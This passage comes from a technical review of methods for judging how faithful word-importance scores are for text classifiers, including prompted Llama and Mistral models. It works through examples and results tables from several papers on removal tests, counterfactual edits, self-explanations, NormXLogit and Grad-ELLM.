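| Measure | Average diagnosticity | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | .394 | .358 | .428 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | .529 | .526 | .516 |
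| Sufficiency | .349 | .300 | .368 |
| Soft sufficiency | .462 | .444 | .467 |

The soft versions scored higher in 16 of 18 cases. But random guessing would score .5, and only soft comprehensiveness exceeded that, by very little. Ties count as failures, which may explain some of the values below .5. Diagnosticity also assumes that real methods are more faithful than random scores. Gradient × input and integrated gradients from zeros are often close to random in BERT. If they were here, it would be correct to rate them no higher than random scores.

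Another weakness of the formulas is that the scores determine how much to erase. If a method gives every token a score of 1, soft comprehensiveness erases the whole text and soft sufficiency keeps all of it, so both reach their maximum even though the method has not told any words apart. The ordinary measures avoid this by removing the same number of tokens for every method. Whether the soft versions are fair therefore depends on how one converts scores to values between 0 and 1, and gradient norms and signed scores need quite different conversions.

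### Comparing one model with another

Training on masked texts doesn't make the results comparable between models. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in probability as more top-ranked tokens are removed. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that the highest and lowest possible AOPC depend on how the model combines evidence.

Here is an example of the problem. Two models read "superb wonderful film". The first gives "positive" a probability of 1 if it sees *either* adjective and 0 otherwise. The second requires *both*. "Film" has no effect in either model. Removing the three words one at a time gives these falls in probability:

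| Model | Order of removal | Falls | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either adjective | superb, wonderful, film | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| Either adjective | film, superb, wonderful | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| Both adjectives | superb, wonderful, film | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Both adjectives | film, superb, wonderful | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |

The best possible ranking for the first model gets the same AOPC as the worst possible ranking for the second, so a researcher who compared the two values would learn about the models' logic but nothing about the rankings.

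The paper rescales each AOPC using the lowest and highest values possible for that model, so that the worst ranking would get 0 and the best 1 for each model. This preserves comparisons between methods on the same model. However, finding those limits takes a lot of computation, because a text of *n* tokens has *n*! possible orders.

Dividing by the result for random scores takes less computation but doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the average AOPC over all six orders is 0.44 for the first model and 0.89 for the second, so the best ranking is 1.5 times as good as random for the first model but only 1.125 times as good for the second. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* relies on such ratios, so part of the gap it found between a French RoBERTa and XLM-R could come from the models rather than the importance scores.

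### When the method resembles the test

If a removal measure defines a good explanation, one can search for the order of words that maximizes it. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) does this with beam search for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the difference between the two. The version that keeps only one candidate order at each step did clearly better than LIME, the best of the ordinary methods, and ran more than ten times faster. Keeping more than ten candidates improved the results very little. The paper concludes that anyone who accepts these measures as the standard of quality has no reason not to use the search.

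Beam search can't stay fast on long texts, because the number of model runs grows with the square of the length. With ten candidates, a 200-token review needs up to 10 × 200² = 400,000 runs. Beam search also isn't guaranteed to find the best order. On BoolQ with masked fine-tuning, signed leave-one-out had a RACU of 323%, compared with 261% for beam search.

Others doubt the measures because they are easy to optimize. Hase and colleagues discuss an example from De Cao and colleagues, in which a model reads a string of digits and decides whether it contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer "more 8s" returns a single 8, yet De Cao and colleagues have evidence that the model counts all the 8s and 1s. Hase and colleagues reply that the problem is the objective, not the search. If a user wants to know which digits the model counted, someone has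 to define precisely what it means for the model to count a digit, and a search can then look for those digits.

Their reply is a convincing defence of search, but it weakens the case for ranking attribution methods by removal tests. Leave-one-out does nearly the same thing as the test, so it has an advantage over gradient scores. That advantage is legitimate if the user wants to know what would happen without certain words. For other purposes, a test that removes nothing is needed to show that leave-one-out is better than gradient scores. One such test would be to plant words that decide the label in the training data of a model with masked fine-tuning, but neither Hase and colleagues nor Madsen and colleagues tried this.

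## Classification by prompting a generative language model

Most of the classifiers in the earlier experiments end in a layer trained to give one logit per class. A generative language model such as Llama can classify without such a layer. The user gives the model the review in a prompt and asks for its sentiment, and the model computes a next-token logit for every entry in its vocabulary. If the logit for "Positive" is higher than the one for "Negative", the review is classified as positive.

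### Which logit to differentiate

The simplest choice is the logit of the label word that the model produced. But this logit depends both on how strongly the prompt calls for a label of any kind and on how strongly it favours this label over the other. Subtracting the other label's logit leaves only the second part:

$$s_{\text{Positive}} - s_{\text{Negative}} = \log \frac{p(\text{Positive})}{p(\text{Negative})}$$

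The equation holds because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum over the vocabulary. The gradient of this difference is called a contrastive gradient, and the subtracted label is called the foil.

Suppose the prompt is "Review: superb film. Positive or Negative? Answer:". These are invented gradients for three of its tokens, with two entries per embedding:

| Token | Gradient of the "Positive" logit | Gradient of the "Negative" logit | L2 norm, "Positive" only | L2 norm, difference |
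|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (0.5, 0.2) | (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| film | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Answer | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.7) | 1.00 | 0.10 |

"Answer" has the largest gradient for the "Positive" logit because it signals that a label comes next. It affects the "Negative" logit almost equally, so it ranks last when we take the gradient of the difference between the two logits.

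For a norm score, one has to subtract the gradients before taking the norm. Subtracting the two norms instead would give 0.04 for "superb", 0.17 for "film" and 0.08 for "Answer", which puts "superb" last. For gradient × input, the order makes no difference because the dot product is linear in the gradient.

Gradient methods score every token in the prompt, including the instructions. The instructions' scores may be useful to someone debugging the prompt, but someone who wants to know which part of the review decided the answer should rank only the review's tokens. Removal tests should also leave the instructions in place, since without them the model may produce something other than a label. The prompt's ending can matter too. In its Llama experiments, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) appended the markers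 that open the model's turn, because otherwise the output might not have followed the required format.

If the tokenizer splits a label such as "contradiction" into several tokens, one can differentiate the sum of those tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it.

A backward pass also takes a lot of memory, because it needs intermediate results from every layer in addition to the weights. At 16 bits per weight, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB, and those of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB. Huang and Chan ran models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on one 48 GB graphics card, but compressed a 70-billion-parameter Llama to 4 bits per weight to run it on an 80 GB card. With the smaller Llama, a plain gradient took 0.63 seconds per film review, while integrated gradients with only 16 steps took 6.45 seconds.

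### Rewriting the important words

Removal tests on generative models still have the problem of damaged text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, avoid it by having a second language model, the editor, write new words in place of the important ones:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores.
2. Give the editor the masked text and the foil, here the label with the second-highest logit.
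3. Let the editor fill the gaps so that the text fits the foil.
4. If the classifier still predicts the original label, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

If a score ranks "superb" and "never" first in "A superb film, never dull", the editor can reverse the prediction by replacing those two words to get "A tedious film, often dull". The measure is the average percentage of tokens masked (lower is better), and texts whose label never changed count as 50%.

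The classifiers were two versions of Gemma-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters. One was fine-tuned separately on each dataset, and the other was an instruction-tuned version used as it came. Each result covers 200 texts. The scores were contrastive, and they included erasure, which is occlusion with zero vectors, and KernelSHAP, which fits a linear model as LIME does but with weights derived from Shapley values. This table averages the results over three editors:

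| Score | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | Fine-tuned: IMDB | Fine-tuned: AG News | Instruction-tuned: SST-2 | Instruction-tuned: IMDB | Instruction-tuned: AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| L2 norm | 33.9 | 31.3 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Erasure | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
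| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

The norms did best on the fine-tuned sentiment classifiers, well ahead of gradient × input, even though this test, like removal tests, should favour signed scores.

The chance-level results for integrated gradients are less convincing. The method used a zero baseline and only 5 steps, and its contrastive formula differs from the one for gradients. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed integrated gradients separately for the predicted label and the foil, divided each list of scores by its Euclidean norm, and then subtracted. This can change the ranking of tokens. For example, if two tokens score (4, 3) for the predicted label and (0.5, 0) for the foil, the plain difference is (3.5, 3), which ranks the first token higher.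 After normalization, the lists are (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), and their difference is (−0.2, 0.6), which ranks the second token higher. The foil's scores get as much weight as the predicted label's, even when the text hardly affects the foil. KernelSHAP used the same formula and also did no better than random on the fine-tuned classifiers. Edin and colleagues, who didn't normalize in this way, had found that integrated gradients did far better than gradient × input on film reviews with a Gemma model of similar size.

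The differences were much smaller with the instruction-tuned model. On sentiment, the best scores needed about 4 percentage points fewer edits than random ones, and on AG News no score was consistently better than random.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also checked whether the edited texts were natural. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if the classifier gave it a lower likelihood than it gave 99% of the original texts. For the instruction-tuned model on SST-2, with words chosen by the L1 norm, between 1% and 8% of edited texts were out-of-distribution, depending on the editor, compared with 20% after deletion and 95% after masking. For the fine-tuned model, almost no texts were out-of-distribution under any treatment. They interpret this as a sign of robustness, but they also cite evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to unusual text, so the check may no longer detect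 unnatural texts for this model.

The paper presents its experiments as next-word prediction, but the predicted words are class labels, so the results are directly relevant to prompted classification. They are weaker evidence about ordinary text generation, where thousands of words could serve as the foil. The evidence is limited for both uses because the editor has learned which words usually express sentiment. A fixed list of such words would probably do well here, as it would in tests with retraining.

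### Asking the model to explain itself

Instead of using gradients, the user can ask a prompted model which words were important. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares these explanations with attribution scores for the label word. It uses Mistral and two Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on e-SNLI, FEVER (deciding whether a passage supports or refutes a claim) and MedicalBios (choosing one of five medical occupations for a short biography).

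The faithfulness test masked as many words as people had highlighted in each text and counted how often the model's answer changed. Before fine-tuning, this test was useless on e-SNLI for Mistral and Llama 2, because masking the *entire* text never changed their answers. Their accuracy was close to chance, and Llama 2 answered "entailment" in more than 80% of cases. If the text hardly affects the answer, no ranking of its words can do well. Anyone who tests scores for a prompted classifier should therefore first check how often the answer changes when the whole text is masked.

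Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the classification tasks. The table gives percentages averaged over the three fine-tuned models. Agreement is the F1 score between the selected words and the human highlights.

| Source of the words | Agreement: e-SNLI | Agreement: FEVER | Agreement: MedicalBios | Changed answers: e-SNLI | Changed answers: FEVER | Changed answers: MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
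| Prompted explanation | 36.6 | 26.5 | 51.8 | 23.9 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| Attention weights | 34.5 | 35.5 | 33.4 | 34.9 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| Saliency | 47.0 | 38.2 | 40.9 | 47.2 | 12.3 | 16.0 |
| Input × gradient | 46.1 | 37.9 | 42.5 | 44.4 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 | 27.3 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Human highlights | – | – | – | 50.3 | 17.0 | 18.9 |

After fine-tuning, a gradient score changed the most answers for every combination of model and dataset. On MedicalBios, the prompted explanations were more plausible than the gradient scores but less faithful, since they agreed best with people but changed fewer answers.

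On e-SNLI, fine-tuning raised agreement from 40.9 to 47.0 for saliency but lowered it from 42.9 to 36.6 for prompted explanations. Learning the task evidently changed which words influenced the label without making the model better at identifying them.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, prompted explanations sometimes contained too few words, or words that weren't in the text, so the test masked less text for them. This may partly explain why they did worse than random words on e-SNLI. Second, the result is less clear for models without fine-tuning. All three models were at least 83% accurate on MedicalBios before fine-tuning, so the test was already meaningful there. At that stage, masking the words in Llama 3's prompted explanations changed 36.9% of its answers, compared with 28.8% for input × gradient. The gradient scores did better for the other two models.

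Fayyaz and colleagues computed their scores with Inseq, a library for explaining generative models, and don't state which aggregation rule they used. Their results suggest that they used norms. For Llama 2 after fine-tuning, saliency and input × gradient differed by at most about 1.3 points on every measure, which would be surprising if one were a norm and the other a signed dot product. Saliency also performed far too well to be a signed mean. If so, the "input × gradient" row describes a product norm, and the study has no results for the signed dot product, gradient × input.

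The words people highlighted changed more answers on average than the words any method selected, even though people made their choices without reference to the models. The attribution scores therefore missed some words that affected the answer.

### NormXLogit and the length of an embedding

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, propose a score that needs no backward pass. It takes the vector that the model's last layer computes for each token, applies the classifier's output layer to it, and reads off the logit for the predicted class. It then multiplies this logit by the length of the token's input embedding:

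$$\text{NormXLogit}_t = \lVert e_t \rVert_2 \; s_k(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the token's final vector and *k* is the predicted class. The reason for including the length is that rarer, more informative words tend to have longer embeddings.

The experiments used BERT, DeBERTa (a later model of the same kind) and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. All three were fine-tuned with an output layer for the classes, so even the Llama results don't come from prompted label words. The competitors were the gradient norm, gradient × input and integrated gradients, each reduced to one number per token by an L1 norm. These are the results for Llama 2 on film reviews (SST-2), sentence pairs (MNLI) and questions with possible answers (QNLI), averaged over different shares of removed tokens:

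| Score | Compr., SST-2 | Compr., MNLI | Compr., QNLI | Sufficiency, SST-2 | Sufficiency, MNLI | Sufficiency, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .256 | .421 | .284 | .241 | .404 | .285 |
| Gradient norm | .216 | .364 | .334 | .260 | .413 | .236 |
| Gradient × input, L1 | .236 | .442 | .353 | .230 | .365 | .205 |
| Integrated gradients, L1 | .220 | .448 | .336 | .256 | .442 | .228 |
| Embedding length alone | .299 | .420 | .272 | .210 | .315 | .241 |
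| Logit alone | .341 | .518 | .378 | .176 | .423 | .237 |
| NormXLogit | .341 | .519 | .363 | .177 | .432 | .247 |

(Higher is better for comprehensiveness, lower for sufficiency.)

Abbasi and colleagues claim that NormXLogit is more faithful than gradient methods. This is true for Llama 2 on comprehensiveness, but on sufficiency NormXLogit did worse than random scores on MNLI and worse than all three gradient scores on QNLI. The pattern was stronger for BERT on QNLI, where NormXLogit's sufficiency was .265, compared with .162 for the gradient norm and .272 for random scores. They acknowledge the weakness and attribute it to words that matter only in context.

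The comparison was also unfair to gradient × input and integrated gradients. It used the L1 norm, which discards their signs, while NormXLogit keeps its sign, an advantage in removal tests. Abbasi and colleagues should have included the usual sum. The gradient norm has no sign, so its poor result on SST-2 with Llama 2 is harder to dismiss.

For Llama 2, the logit alone did about as well as the logit multiplied by the embedding length. Including the length helped more for BERT on SST-2, raising comprehensiveness from .364 to .423. Multiplying the two is also a problem because adding the same number to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the ranking of tokens. For example, two tokens with lengths of 1 and 2 and logits of 3 and 1 score 3 and 2, so the first ranks higher. If every logit rises by 2, they score 5 and 6, and the second ranks higher.

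For a model like Llama, the logit part of a token's score is the logit that the classifier would assign if the text stopped at that token, though the paper doesn't mention this. The classifier applies its output layer to the last token's vector, and each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "a superb film", the logit part for "film" is the logit for the whole phrase, so it also reflects "superb". The method would be even harder to justify with prompting, because the vector at "superb" is used to predict the next word, and the logit for "Positive" at that point may have little to do with the eventual label.

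Embedding length alone beat all three gradient scores on SST-2 by both measures, although it ignores the prediction. A score that ignores the prediction also did well in the translation test.

NormXLogit has the advantage of using little memory. On a 48 GB card, Abbasi and colleagues could process 750 texts of 512 tokens at once with BERT, compared with 100 for a plain gradient and 2 for integrated gradients. The paper's "750×" memory saving is relative to DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through BERT's layers and could process only one text at a time. But DecompX had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than NormXLogit on all three classification tasks.

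### Grad-ELLM and a fairer soft test

Huang and Chan combine gradients with attention in a method called Grad-ELLM. In each attention layer, the last position of the prompt collects a value vector $v_i$ from every token *i* and adds them up with weights $\lambda_i$ to produce an output vector *o*. The method scores each token by

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}\, \lambda_i\, v_{i,c}\Big)$$

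where *s* is the logit of the label word. With ordinary attention weights, the sum would be gradient × input applied to the token's share of *o*. Grad-ELLM replaces these weights with the similarities from which attention computes them, rescaled to between 0 and 1, so that more tokens get a substantial weight. It adds up the scores over several layers. Because earlier layers have already mixed information between positions, a value vector collected from "dull" may carry the effect of "never", and "dull" then gets the credit for both.

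To evaluate Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan revised the soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which can favor methods that give every token a high score. In their test on IMDb with Llama, soft sufficiency kept about 80 tokens on average for random scores, 62 for Grad-ELLM and 18 to 21 for the competing gradient methods. Random scores got a better result (.132) than any of those competing methods (at most .089).

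Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5. With α = 2.75 they become about 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002, which average 0.3. Every method now keeps the same expected share of tokens, and the result is the area under the curve as π goes from 0.05 to 0.95. These are the values of the revised comprehensiveness for the classification tasks, where higher is better:

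| Score | Llama: IMDb | Llama: SST-2 | Llama: BoolQ | Mistral: IMDb | Mistral: SST-2 | Mistral: BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .412 | .312 | 1.888 | .420 | .466 | .403 |
| Attention weights | .433 | .296 | 1.574 | .463 | .336 | .471 |
| Saliency | .399 | .290 | 2.221 | .489 | .374 | .498 |
| Input × gradient | .402 | .303 | 2.195 | .496 | .384 | .491 |
| Integrated gradients | .410 | .304 | 2.153 | .442 | .435 | .474 |
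| Grad-ELLM | .437 | .315 | 2.398 | .436 | .431 | .497 |

Grad-ELLM had the best average for both models over these tasks and two text-generation tasks, but the table gives little reason to prefer it for classification. On SST-2 it beat random scores by .003 with Llama and did worse than them with Mistral. Without BoolQ, attention weights would have a higher Llama average than Grad-ELLM.

The BoolQ values also suggest a problem with the measure, which divides the change in output by the change from setting the whole input to zero. A value of 2.4 means that partial erasure changed the output far more than complete erasure did. The change in output covers the probabilities of the entire vocabulary, so it can be large because the model stopped producing a label, even if its preference between "true" and "false" stayed the same. Controlling how much text is kept fixes a flaw in the soft tests,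 but it doesn't make the erased inputs more natural.

The gradient methods were at a disadvantage here too. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they reported, but left the gradient methods at Inseq's default settings apart from the 16 integration steps. They don't state how they reduced each token's gradient to one number. Saliency and input × gradient again had very similar results, which suggests that they took norms for both.

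In a separate test that deleted tokens in order and counted changed labels, attention weights did better than Grad-ELLM for both models on average over the three classification tasks. Attention weights also had higher revised comprehensiveness than Grad-ELLM for the 70-billion-parameter Llama on sentiment, with .211 versus .207 on IMDb and .334 versus .323 on SST-2.
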